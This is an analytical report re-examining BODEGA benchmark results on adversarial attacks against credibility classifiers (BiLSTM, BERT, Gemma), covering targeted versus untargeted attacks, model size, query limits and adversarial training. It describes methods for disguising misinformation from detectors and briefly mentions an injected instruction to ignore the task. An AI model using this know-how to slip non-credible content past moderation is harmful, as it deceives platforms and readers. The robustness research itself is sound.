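| Gemma 2B | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 |
| Average | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.47 |

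Targeting roughly doubles the rumour score for the BiLSTM, BERT and Gemma 7B, but it makes fact checking harder to attack for every victim classifier. The averages for the four tasks differ by up to 0.31 in untargeted attacks but only 0.09 in targeted ones, and propaganda moves from third to first in the ranking.

The order can also change for a single victim. In untargeted attacks on Gemma 7B, rumours have by far the lowest score, at 0.21. In targeted attacks, news has the lowest, at 0.31, and rumours score 0.44. A developer relying on the untargeted results would conclude that Gemma 7B protects a platform better against rumours than against hyperpartisan news. The reverse is true when an attacker wants to get non-credible texts past it.

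The summary by Przybyła and colleagues doesn't fully match these figures. They describe targeted attacks on news as harder for every victim except BERT, but the exception is Gemma 2B, whose score rises from 0.55 to 0.57, while BERT's falls from 0.60 to 0.57. They also describe untargeted attacks on propaganda as always much more difficult, but BERT scores 0.50 in both settings.

### Why the direction of the change matters

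A targeted test omits all credible texts, as well as the non-credible texts that the victim classifier had already misclassified. Because there are only two categories, the attack on each remaining text has the same aim as in an untargeted test, so any difference in success rate between the two tests must come mainly from the omitted texts.

The clearest example is BERT-ATTACK against Gemma 7B on rumours. In the full results from Przybyła and colleagues, it succeeds on 52% of the threads in the untargeted test and 100% in the targeted one. One can estimate its success rate on the omitted threads from the following formula, where t is the share of threads that qualify for the targeted test:

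Untargeted success = t × targeted success + (1 − t) × success on omitted threads

The attack set has 136 non-credible threads out of 415. If Gemma 7B's recall is the same as its F-score, 0.72, it correctly classifies about 98 of them, which makes t about 0.24. Then

0.52 = 0.24 × 1.00 + 0.76 × r

and r, the success rate on the omitted threads, is about 0.37. The exact recall matters little here. An F-score of 0.72 is impossible with a recall below 0.57, and any recall from 0.57 to 1 gives an estimate between 0.29 and 0.41.

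The omitted threads include some credible ones that Gemma 7B wrongly classified as rumours, about 38 if Gemma 7B's precision is also 0.72. If BERT-ATTACK also changed all 38 of those decisions, it would have succeeded on only about 29% of the threads that Gemma 7B had classified as credible. On these assumptions, BERT-ATTACK is more than three times as likely to succeed in turning a "rumour" decision into a "credible" one as the reverse.

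The next table repeats the estimate for BERT-ATTACK on every task, again assuming that recall equals the F-score.

| Task | BERT, all texts | BERT, targeted | BERT, omitted texts (estimate) | Gemma 7B, all texts | Gemma 7B, targeted | Gemma 7B, omitted texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 95% | 97% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 79% | 68% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Fact checking | 77% | 62% | 91% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
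| Rumours | 44% | 69% | 36% | 52% | 100% | 37% |

The difficulty of attacking rumour threads seems to lie in making credible threads look like rumours. BERT-ATTACK disguises every rumour that Gemma 7B had detected, using 202 queries per thread, compared with 977 in the untargeted test. These figures weaken the explanation that rumour threads are hard to attack because the signs of credibility are spread over many posts. If that were the main reason, rumours should also be hard to disguise.

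A simple explanation is that damaging a cue is easier than creating one. DeepWordBug misspells words, which mostly makes them harder to recognise and rarely adds anything new. Against the BiLSTM, it succeeds on 91% of the targeted rumour threads but only 24% of all threads. By the same calculation, its success rate on the omitted threads is about 7%. If the BiLSTM detects rumours from certain words, misspelling those words can remove the evidence, but misspelling words in a credible thread is unlikely to make it look like a rumour.

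In fact checking, the same kind of damage pushes decisions in the opposite direction. A classifier recognises a supported claim by its match with the evidence, and more changes break a match than create one. Against BERT, DeepWordBug succeeds on 27% of the refuted claims in the targeted test and an estimated 76% of the texts omitted from that test, nearly all of which are supported claims.

The balance of the training data may also explain the difference. Non-credible texts are a minority in the propaganda and rumour data but not in the news and fact-checking data. A victim trained mostly on credible texts may tend to choose "credible" whenever an edit makes a text hard to classify. To separate the two explanations, researchers could retrain each rumour classifier on equal numbers of credible and non-credible threads. If rumours remained much easier to disguise than to create, the training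 balance could not be the main cause.

The news task fits neither explanation well. Attacks change BERT's decisions about equally easily in both directions, but they are much more likely to make Gemma 7B label a credible article hyperpartisan than the reverse. Both models were trained on the same articles, so the task alone cannot explain the asymmetry.

### The effect of a query limit

The order of the tasks also depends on how many queries an attacker can make. Without a limit, BERT-ATTACK scores higher against BERT on news than on any other task. With the 50-query limit, the scores of both BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack on news fall to zero, according to Przybyła and colleagues. An article allows many harmless edits, but they help little if the attacker cannot test enough of them.

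If we compare the best attack on BERT for each task within this limit, fact checking becomes the easiest task to attack and rumours remain the hardest. But all these attacks are untargeted, so they don't show how well a rumour classifier would stop someone who has only 50 attempts to disguise a rumour.

### Results from other classification tasks

Earlier evidence suggested that fake news was harder to attack than other kinds of text. BERT's accuracy after the TextFooler attack was highest on fake news. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with two smaller classifiers, a convolutional network and a recurrent one, which kept about 16% accuracy on fake news but at most 3.8% on news topics and reviews.

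They also found that TextFooler could easily make a real article look fake, while the reverse was much harder. The overall figure may therefore understate how well these classifiers resist an attacker who wants to spread fake news. For example, if half of the articles were fake, and every article BERT still classified correctly after the attack was one of these, BERT would have caught nearly 40% of the fake articles despite an overall accuracy of only 19.3%.

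This seems to conflict with BODEGA, where news is one of the easiest tasks to attack, but the two studies use different labels and victim classifiers. BODEGA's news classifiers have to recognise articles from partisan publishers, and none has an F-score above 0.78. The BERT model in the TextFooler study identified fake news with 97.8% accuracy before the attack, so its decisions may have been further from the threshold. Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. This pattern doesn't hold across BODEGA's tasks, where the fact-checking classifiers are the most accurate and also among the easiest to fool.

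More recent work with large language models gives a different order. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which had received instructions for each task but no special training. They attacked only harmful or false texts that the victim had classified correctly, so their tests resemble BODEGA's targeted attacks. A language model rewrote each text, and another instance of the same model judged whether the new version was similar enough to the original. The table shows the success rates of their main attack.

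| Type of text | GPT-4o, attacked by GPT-4o | Llama, attacked by Llama | Llama, attacked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or offensive speech | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Toxic comments | 75% | 86% | 53% |
| Fake news | 65% | 100% | 61% |
| Text-message spam | 52% | 64% | 53% |
| Spam from a second dataset | 47% | 61% | 48% |

In the first two columns, fake news is the easiest category to attack when Llama is the victim, but only the third easiest when GPT-4o is. The change of victim may not explain this difference, because the attacker and the judge of similarity changed too. When GPT-4o was both the attacker and the judge against Llama, the success rate on fake news fell from 100% to 61%, close to the rate against GPT-4o itself.

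Llama's similarity scores may have been too high. Sultana and colleagues noticed that it gave high scores to spam messages that a simpler version of their attack had cut down to fragments. The same problem could have inflated the fake news result, although they don't report checking this.

Hate speech is the easiest or second-easiest category in all three columns. This may be another case where removing a cue is enough, since toning down an insult can leave little for the classifier to detect. It can also make the text no longer hateful, in which case the classifier's new decision is correct.

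BODEGA's high scores for fact checking may not carry over to evidence-based detectors. *CAMOUFLAGE* reports that standard attacks succeeded at most 1.16% of the time against one such detector, Perplexity, though the attacks had to search for examples on a substitute model instead of Perplexity itself.

### When to average over tasks

An average over tasks is a reasonable way to compare two attacks if both faced the same tasks and victim classifiers, with the same goal and query limit, and one does better on most tasks. The average is less useful when the ranking changes from task to task. In the InCrediblAE shared task, SINAI had the lowest overall average of the six teams, at 0.35, but its 0.82 against BERT on fact checking was the best result for that combination. Przybyła and colleagues warn that the averaged ranking does not fully describe the results.

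Large changes on individual tasks can also cancel out in the average, which then understates the effect of the attacker's goal. When attacks are targeted rather than untargeted, Gemma 7B's best-attack score is 0.14 lower on news and 0.23 higher on rumours, but its average rises only from 0.42 to 0.45.

The overall result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Averaging the four task scores counts every task equally, although a platform may receive far more rumours than partisan articles. A developer who knows the platform's traffic can weight the tasks accordingly, using targeted scores if the main concern is non-credible content getting through. Pooling all the attacked texts into one average weights each task by the number of texts it contributes. In a targeted test of Gemma 7B, fact checking would contribute about 199 texts and propaganda about 84, if recall again equals the F-score.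 Fact checking would then count more than twice as much as propaganda, because its attack set contains more non-credible texts and Gemma 7B detects a larger share of them.

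## Comparing results across victims of different sizes

Larger language models usually classify unmodified texts better, but in the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues conclude that classifiers based on new large language models are usually more vulnerable to attack than their predecessors. They report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT, and suggest that a smaller model may be the better choice where attacks are likely. Their results support this suggestion for fact checking. On the other tasks, how the victims rank by vulnerability depends on the attack method, the attacker's goal and how one averages the scores.

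### Where the 27% comes from

The figure compares the best-attack scores for targeted fact checking, which are 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. The first is 1.27 times the second, but the absolute difference is only 0.11. BERT-ATTACK achieves both scores. It causes Gemma 7B to miss 80% of the refuted claims it had detected, and BERT to miss 62% of those it had detected. The successful examples preserve about as much meaning and spelling against one model as against the other, so almost all of the difference in scores comes from the success rate.

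The table shows the best-attack scores again, this time with each victim's percentage difference from BERT.

| Setting and task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, news | 0.61 (+7%) | 0.57 | 0.57 (0%) | 0.31 (−46%) |
| Targeted, propaganda | 0.66 (+32%) | 0.50 | 0.55 (+10%) | 0.53 (+6%) |
| Targeted, fact checking | 0.59 (+44%) | 0.41 | 0.50 (+22%) | 0.52 (+27%) |
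| Targeted, rumours | 0.62 (+59%) | 0.39 | 0.41 (+5%) | 0.44 (+13%) |
| Untargeted, news | 0.64 (+7%) | 0.60 | 0.55 (−8%) | 0.45 (−25%) |
| Untargeted, propaganda | 0.54 (+8%) | 0.50 | 0.50 (0%) | 0.44 (−12%) |
| Untargeted, fact checking | 0.61 (+15%) | 0.53 | 0.57 (+8%) | 0.58 (+9%) |
| Untargeted, rumours | 0.32 (+60%) | 0.20 | 0.30 (+50%) | 0.21 (+5%) |

The smallest victim, the BiLSTM, is the most vulnerable in every row, so vulnerability doesn't simply increase with size. The claim is about the three pretrained models. In targeted attacks, the Gemma models score higher than BERT in six of eight comparisons, which fits the word "usually". In untargeted attacks, they score higher in only four, and in one of those by only 0.01.

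The biggest percentage increase from BERT to Gemma is 50%, for Gemma 2B in untargeted attacks on rumours. Przybyła and colleagues probably don't mention it because they discuss victim size only for targeted attacks. Percentages also exaggerate differences between low scores. The 50% increase is a difference of 0.10, slightly smaller than the 0.11 difference for the 27% increase. The largest difference is a decrease of 0.26, from BERT to Gemma 7B in targeted attacks on news.

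### Averaging over tasks and attacks

The table below averages each victim's scores over the four tasks, calculated from Przybyła and colleagues' tables, which don't include these averages. The first two rows use only the best attack for each task, and the last two use the mean of all eight attacks.

| Average over four tasks | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack, targeted | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
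| Best attack, untargeted | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| All eight attacks, targeted | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| All eight attacks, untargeted | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Gemma 7B, the largest victim, is the least vulnerable in every row. In the last row, vulnerability falls steadily as size increases.

Gemma 7B's low best-attack average comes mostly from the news task. Without that task, its targeted average rises to 0.50, making it the most vulnerable of the three models (Gemma 2B averages 0.49 and BERT 0.43). In untargeted attacks, it ties with BERT at 0.41. A developer detecting partisan articles and one checking claims could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

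Even on fact checking, the 27% figure depends on using only the best attack. In the targeted setting, the mean score of all eight attacks is 0.27 against BERT, 0.24 against Gemma 7B and 0.23 against Gemma 2B. Five of the eight attacks score lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT.

The best-attack score assumes an attacker who knows which method works best against the victim, while the mean assumes one who picks one of the eight methods at random. A security test should normally assume the more capable attacker, so the best-attack score is the safer guide. But it makes the Gemma results depend heavily on BERT-ATTACK, which has the highest score, or ties for it, in all eight targeted tests on the two Gemma models.

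### How the choice of attack changes the answer

The table shows Przybyła and colleagues' success rates for untargeted attacks on fact checking, where every victim faces the same 405 texts.

| Attack method | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 53% | 9% | 6% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 86% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| BAE | 55% | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| Genetic | 90% | 79% | 68% | 73% |
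| PWWS | 82% | 69% | 63% | 62% |
| TextFooler | 82% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| SememePSO | 76% | 64% | 62% | 58% |
| SCPN | 75% | 90% | 51% | 50% |

Gemma 7B looks far more robust than BERT under DeepWordBug but slightly less robust under BERT-ATTACK. BAE is the only other method that succeeds more often against Gemma 7B than against BERT.

The tokeniser could explain the results for DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The BiLSTM and BERT differ greatly in size and pretraining but use the same tokeniser, and DeepWordBug succeeds about equally often against them. It succeeds far less often against the two Gemma models, which use a different tokeniser. However, Gemma's pretraining also used far more text than BERT's, so Gemma may instead have learned to handle misspellings. The pattern is also less clear on news, where DeepWordBug succeeds on 53% of articles against the BiLSTM, 29% against BERT,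 31% against Gemma 2B and 18% against Gemma 7B.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a second BiLSTM with Gemma's tokeniser. Since the BiLSTM has no pretraining, its tokeniser is easy to replace. If DeepWordBug's success rate fell well below 58%, the tokeniser would be at least partly responsible.

BERT-ATTACK's results need a different explanation. One possibility is that BERT-ATTACK, like BAE, takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions. A word to which BERT assigns a high probability may have less effect on a BERT classifier, which started from the same pretrained weights, than on an unrelated model. BERT would then look unusually robust against these two attacks.

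The published scores allow a rough test of this idea. The next table shows the BODEGA scores, averaged over the four tasks, for the two attacks that use BERT and for the four other attacks that replace words.

| | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, words from BERT | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Untargeted, words from elsewhere | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Targeted, words from BERT | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
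| Targeted, words from elsewhere | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

As the kinship hypothesis predicts, the attacks that use BERT do slightly worse than the others against BERT and slightly better against both Gemma models. But they also do worse against the BiLSTM, which doesn't share BERT's pretrained weights, so shared weights can't be the full explanation. The differences are only about 0.01 to 0.03 and may not mean much.

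The BiLSTM and BERT share a tokeniser that ignores capital letters. It removes most of the stray changes to capitals and spacing that many attack methods make, but Gemma's tokeniser does not. BODEGA's scoring ignores those changes, so an attack could change a Gemma victim's decision partly through formatting without losing points.

Tokenising texts without replacing any words, the test suggested earlier for the semantic scores, would also show how many of Gemma's decisions change because of formatting alone. DeepWordBug changes only 6% of Gemma 7B's decisions in fact checking, so if it alters formatting in the same way as BERT-ATTACK, the effect of formatting on that task must be small.

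Another possibility is that some of BERT-ATTACK's edits change the correct answer. A victim that relates claims to evidence more accurately would change its decision more often after such an edit, so more attacks on it would count as successful.

This would explain why Gemma, the more accurate fact checker, resists misspellings but not BERT-ATTACK. It also fits the results for PWWS and TextFooler, which look for synonyms and succeed less often against Gemma than against BERT. The replacement words in BERT-ATTACK only have to fit the sentence, so they are more likely than synonyms to change a fact. If this explanation is right, some of the attacks counted as successes against Gemma changed the fact, and Gemma's new answer was correct. People would have to relabel the successful examples for each victim to find out how many.

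### Sampling error

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 27%. If p is an attack's success rate, m is the average BODEGA score of its successful examples and n is the number of texts, the standard error of the average BODEGA score is roughly

Standard error ≈ m × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This ignores differences in quality between successful examples, which add little here. The fact-checking attack set has 205 refuted claims. If each victim's recall equals its F-score, BERT correctly classifies about 192 of them and Gemma 7B about 199. Then

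BERT: 0.66 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 192) ≈ 0.023

Gemma 7B: 0.65 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 199) ≈ 0.018

The difference is 0.11, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 if we treat the two results as independent. In relative terms, the score against Gemma 7B could be about 10% to 45% higher.

The same calculation gives less consistent results for the other tasks. In six targeted comparisons, BERT-ATTACK scores higher against a Gemma model than against BERT, but the difference exceeds the margin of error only in the two on fact checking. For propaganda and rumours, the differences are between 0.02 and 0.05 and the margins are 0.07 or 0.08. On news, the attack scores 0.26 lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT, a difference several times larger than its margin.

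The "up to 27%" figure is also the largest of eight targeted comparisons between Gemma and BERT. The largest of several uncertain results tends to be an overestimate, because chance may have helped make it the largest.

None of these calculations accounts for differences between training runs. Przybyła and colleagues report results for one trained copy of each victim per task. Training the same model again with different random choices, such as the order of the examples, would produce a slightly different classifier, perhaps with different weaknesses. Without several copies of each victim, we can't tell how much of the gap between two victims is due to the training runs rather than the models.

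### Different texts for different victims

In a targeted test, each victim is also tested on a different set of texts. This matters little on fact checking, because the sets for BERT and Gemma 7B must overlap almost completely. On propaganda, the BiLSTM probably detects about 60 of the 123 non-credible sentences and Gemma 7B about 84. If the additional sentences are easier to disguise, they make Gemma 7B look weaker even though it is more accurate.

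One solution is to attack only texts that every victim classified correctly. Another is to count all non-credible texts, including those the victim had missed from the start. The share that passes as credible after an attack is then

Share passed = (1 − recall) + recall × targeted success rate

For a platform, this may be more useful than the success rate alone, since readers see both the texts the classifier misses without any attack and those an attack disguises. The table gives estimates for BERT-ATTACK, again assuming that recall equals the F-score.

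| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 97% | 96% | 96% | 66% |
| Propaganda | 97% | 87% | 91% | 85% |
| Fact checking | 89% | 64% | 77% | 81% |
| Rumours | 97% | 77% | 95% | 100% |

BERT still does best on fact checking and rumours, and Gemma 7B does best on news. On propaganda, Gemma 7B does slightly better than BERT because it misses fewer sentences before the attack. Averaged over the tasks, about 81% of non-credible texts get past BERT and 83% get past Gemma 7B, so the two perform about equally well overall. These figures don't account for how much the attack damages the texts, and they are for an attacker with unlimited queries.

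A classifier can also look robust in a targeted test because it labels too many texts as non-credible. A classifier that always answers "non-credible" can't be attacked in such a test, yet its F-score on news would be 0.667, less than 0.10 below Gemma 7B's. Gemma 7B may be slightly biased this way on news, since attacks change its label from credible to hyperpartisan more easily than the reverse. However, it also resists the change from credible to hyperpartisan better than BERT does, so this bias can't explain all of its advantage. A fairer comparison would adjust each victim's decision threshold so that they all wrongly flag the same share of credible articles.

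### Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B

The two Gemma models are the cleanest comparison of size in BODEGA. Przybyła and colleagues cite the smaller one's lower vulnerability on fact checking and rumours as evidence that size increases vulnerability even within one family. But the gap on fact checking is only 0.02, well within its margin of error of about 0.05. The gap on rumours is 0.03, slightly more than the formula's margin of about 0.02. That margin is probably too small, because the formula ignores variation in the quality of the examples. This variation causes much of the uncertainty here, since BERT-ATTACK succeeds on 93% of the threads against Gemma 2B and on all of them against Gemma 7B.

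The differences are larger where the bigger model is harder to attack. In untargeted attacks, Gemma 7B's best-attack score is lower than Gemma 2B's by 0.10 on news, 0.06 on propaganda and 0.09 on rumours, with margins of about 0.03. In targeted attacks on news, the gap is 0.26, and BERT-ATTACK needs an average of 2,313 queries per article against Gemma 7B, compared with 762 against Gemma 2B.

So if size has any effect in these two models, it mostly makes the larger one harder to attack. But two models are weak evidence for a general trend, especially when the larger has only 3.5 times as many parameters. In targeted attacks on news, BERT's mean score over all eight attacks (0.23) falls between those of Gemma 2B (0.36) and Gemma 7B (0.13). Such a large difference between the two Gemma models, which are otherwise similar, suggests that something other than size, such as the training run, may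 be involved.

### Results with a 50-query limit

In their experiments with TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues attacked the same four victims with at most 50 queries per text. The table shows the highest BODEGA score among their five attacks. All the attacks were untargeted.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Propaganda | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
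| Fact checking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rumours | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The BiLSTM is again the most vulnerable on every task. On fact checking, both Gemma models now score about 21% lower than BERT, whereas without a query limit they scored 8% and 9% higher in the same untargeted setting.

TREPAT causes this reversal. Within 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK succeeds on 31% to 33% of the fact-checking texts against every victim. The simple version of TREPAT, which submits a language model's rewordings whole, succeeds on 79% against the BiLSTM, 64% against BERT, 57% against Gemma 2B and 55% against Gemma 7B. A developer who chose BERT over Gemma for fact checking because of the 27% would have picked the model more vulnerable to this attack.

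Success rates alone can be misleading when comparing victims of different sizes, as in the propaganda task. Simple TREPAT changes 75% of Gemma 7B's decisions and 56% of BERT's, yet its BODEGA score is 0.16 against both. Its successful rewordings are further in meaning from the original against Gemma 7B, with an average semantic score of 0.41, compared with 0.54 against BERT.

Some other results fit the suspicion that formatting affects Gemma. On news, the version of BERT-ATTACK that picks words at random succeeds on 11% of articles against BERT, but on 28% against Gemma 2B and 20% against Gemma 7B. The attack replaces so few words in a long article that a change in capitals or spacing throughout the text could make a noticeable difference. The BiLSTM's rate of 15% also fits, as it uses the same tokeniser as BERT, though it's generally easier to attack.

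Przybyła and colleagues conclude from these experiments that victims based on large modern models are "not necessarily more robust" than BERT. This is a weaker claim than the one in the BODEGA paper, and their results support it better. The average scores of the three pretrained models differ by only 0.02.

### Small networks compared with BERT elsewhere

Other researchers have also found that small networks without pretraining are easier to fool than BERT. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares BERT with two small networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM, on film reviews and news topics. WordCNN is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, and WordLSTM is a recurrent network like the BiLSTM. The attacks were BAE, A2T (a word-replacement method) and GAversary (the paper's own genetic algorithm).

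| Dataset and attack | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no attack | 76.8% | 77.9% | 84.2% |
| Film reviews, A2T | 44.3% | 38.6% | 59.8% |
| Film reviews, BAE | 27.6% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Film reviews, GAversary | 5.8% | 7.0% | 19.5% |
| News topics, no attack | 91.6% | 91.6% | 95.1% |
| News topics, A2T | 82.2% | 77.5% | 82.9% |
| News topics, BAE | 73.9% | 73.5% | 81.6% |
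| News topics, GAversary | 56.9% | 62.1% | 73.2% |

BERT has the highest accuracy after every attack, but it also starts with the highest accuracy. On the news topics dataset, A2T lowers BERT's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points and WordCNN's by only 9.4. BERT loses the least accuracy under the other two attacks on that dataset.

These results match BODEGA's finding that BERT resists attacks better than small networks do. They can't show that size is the reason, because BERT also has a different architecture, and the other two models lack its kind of pretraining. Separating these effects would require training a BERT-sized network from random weights, or pretraining a much smaller one the way BERT was.

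### Varying size within one model family

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) designed *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* specifically to test the effect of size. They used ten models from the Pythia family, whose developers trained every size on the same public collection of text with a consistent architecture. As classifiers, these models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 family is more capable, but its developers have disclosed less about its training.

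They fine-tuned every classifier for three epochs on 20,000 examples, using the same learning-rate schedule for all sizes. As in BODEGA's targeted attacks, they counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack. They trained at least three copies of each classifier with different random seeds and reported the median, which makes one unusual training run less likely to distort the result.

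Unlike BODEGA's attacks, theirs add a string of 10 or 25 tokens, often meaningless, and leave the original text unchanged. The strongest, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), has white-box access, so it can use the model's gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes in the input. In each round, it uses them to find promising replacements for individual tokens in the string and keeps the best one.

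The results for Pythia vary by task:

- On film reviews, GCG succeeds almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, the success rate is higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.
- On an artificial task that asks whether the first word of a prompt is longer than the second, size seems to make no difference.

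Larger Qwen2.5 models appear somewhat more robust on film reviews and on a task about harmful responses, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not reliably more robust unless its developers also train it for safety.

The spam result shows that, even with the same training data and procedure, success rates can move against the general trend over a fifty-fold increase in model size. A comparison of only two Gemma models could therefore show an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on their sizes and the task.

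Differences in accuracy also complicate some of these comparisons. The smallest Pythia model classifies at least 86.1% of the film reviews correctly and the largest at least 95.5%, so some of the larger model's robustness may come from being better at the task. On spam, the two models' accuracy is almost the same, at least 98.0% and 99.0% respectively, but robustness still doesn't increase consistently with size.

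None of these tasks is about misinformation, and a classifier that resists meaningless strings may still be vulnerable to a well-chosen synonym. Howe and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues (2024) that replaces words, which makes it closer to BODEGA, and that found some improvement in robustness with size.

### Separating size from training

Howe and colleagues also measured the effect of adversarial training separately from the effect of size. They started with the fine-tuned classifiers and trained them in rounds. In each round, they attacked the model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. After more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

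This improvement is as large as the biggest effect of model size in their study, and much more consistent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round uses more. Large and small models benefited in proportion, so those that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

Model size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training against strings at the end of a text, the larger models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through it, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Testing only with strings at the end would have missed this weakness at every size.

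Training can also make it look as if size alone provides protection. Howe and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 models would refuse harmful requests and found that larger models were consistently more robust. The developers had already trained these models to follow instructions and behave safely. Howe and colleagues think the larger models probably learned more from that training, since larger models also needed fewer examples in the researchers' own experiments. Anyone comparing only the finished models would attribute the difference to size alone, when it may depend on both size and training.

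A similar experiment with BODEGA would use models of several sizes from one family, each trained several times in the same way, and attack the same texts with the same methods.

### Large models used without fine-tuning

Developers increasingly use large language models as classifiers by giving them written instructions instead of fine-tuning them. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that fewer studies treat such models as victims than examine their use by attackers or defenders, though the number of victim studies is rising. They point out that a system built around a language model can also fail in ways that BODEGA doesn't test, such as when an attacker plants false documents for it to retrieve as evidence or hides instructions in a text.

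Sultana and colleagues found that the choice of attack still matters against victims as large as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They tested their own attacks and PromptAttack, an older method that asks a language model to introduce typos, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase a text. On fake news, PromptAttack succeeded on 0% of texts against Llama and 1.15% against GPT-4o. Their main attack, which analyses why the victim made its decision and revises the text over up to eight rounds of feedback, succeeded on 100% against Llama and 65% against GPT-4o.

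Testing with PromptAttack alone would have made both models look almost perfectly robust, as DeepWordBug does for Gemma on fact checking. The stronger attack is also closer to what an outsider could do, because it uses only the victim's decisions, not its confidence scores. But a language model judged whether the meaning stayed the same, so these success rates aren't comparable with BODEGA scores.

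The study doesn't show how robustness changes with size. Sultana and colleagues considered the smaller Llama 2 13B but left it out because its accuracy was not consistently high without fine-tuning. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o. Both tested models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much more capable ones.

One comparison by Sultana and colleagues does point to a difference in training. They tested an attack that adds instructions to the text for the model to ignore its task and give a different answer. Readers would easily notice the added instructions, so the attack doesn't produce adversarial examples in the usual sense. On fake news, it succeeded on 100% of texts against Llama but only 6% against GPT-4o. In their view, the gap exists because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in the user's text, whereas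 Llama treats both as one continuous text.

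## Repeating the comparison with stronger attacks and an adversarially trained victim

The best-attack scores in the original BODEGA experiments are only minimum estimates of vulnerability, because a new attack may score higher. The best entries in the InCrediblAE shared task scored much higher, averaging 0.76 against BERT over five tasks, compared with 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK. The organisers had trained one of the victims to resist attacks. It did much better than the other victims against BERT-ATTACK, but only slightly better against the strongest entries.

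### How the competition worked

Each of the six teams modified 2,231 texts, from the four BODEGA tasks and the COVID-19 task, for each of three victims. The attacks were untargeted, and the teams could see the victims' scores. He, Song and Massey (2024) add in *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6* that the teams could query a victim as often as they needed. Przybyła and colleagues ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and victim, and ran BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug for comparison.

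The teams could work with the BiLSTM and BERT victims from the start, but the organisers revealed the third, a version of RoBERTa, only a week before the deadline. RoBERTa has almost the same design and size as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on more text. Keeping this victim secret tested whether attacks also work on a classifier that the teams hadn't prepared for. Lower scores against RoBERTa may therefore partly reflect a lack of time to adjust the attacks.

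### How the organisers trained RoBERTa

For each task, the organisers

1. fine-tuned RoBERTa for one epoch on the ordinary training texts,
2. ran BERT-ATTACK on those same texts, with the new classifier as the victim,
3. kept the modified texts that had changed the classifier's decision, and
4. trained the classifier for another epoch on the ordinary texts and the successful examples together.

The modified texts presumably kept the labels of the originals. The classifier could then learn, for example, that a propaganda sentence is still propaganda when it begins with "Given" instead of "Despite". But if an edit changed the correct answer, the classifier would learn from a wrong label. A refuted claim that BERT-ATTACK had accidentally made true, for example, would still be labelled as refuted. Such edits are probably most common in fact checking.

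Step 2 takes a lot of computation. BERT-ATTACK averaged 648 queries per article against BERT, so attacking all 60,235 news articles in the training set would take about 39 million queries. The organisers attacked only 6,000 articles, so adversarial examples made up at most 9% of the news texts in the second epoch. They also went through these steps only once, whereas Howe and colleagues repeated them over several rounds.

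### The leading entries

OpenFact, the winning entry by Lewoniewski and colleagues, combines several word-replacement methods, applying another to the same text when one fails to change the victim's decision. One combination starts with a modified BERT-ATTACK that searches more thoroughly for the best position and replaces up to seven words, then falls back on a genetic algorithm. Another combines a greedy synonym search with TextFooler. For the three tasks with short texts, the team used CLARE, which masks part of a text and fills the gap with a language model's suggestions, so it can insert or merge words as well as replace them. Combining methods suits the BODEGA score because a failure counts as 0, while even a clumsy success adds to the score.

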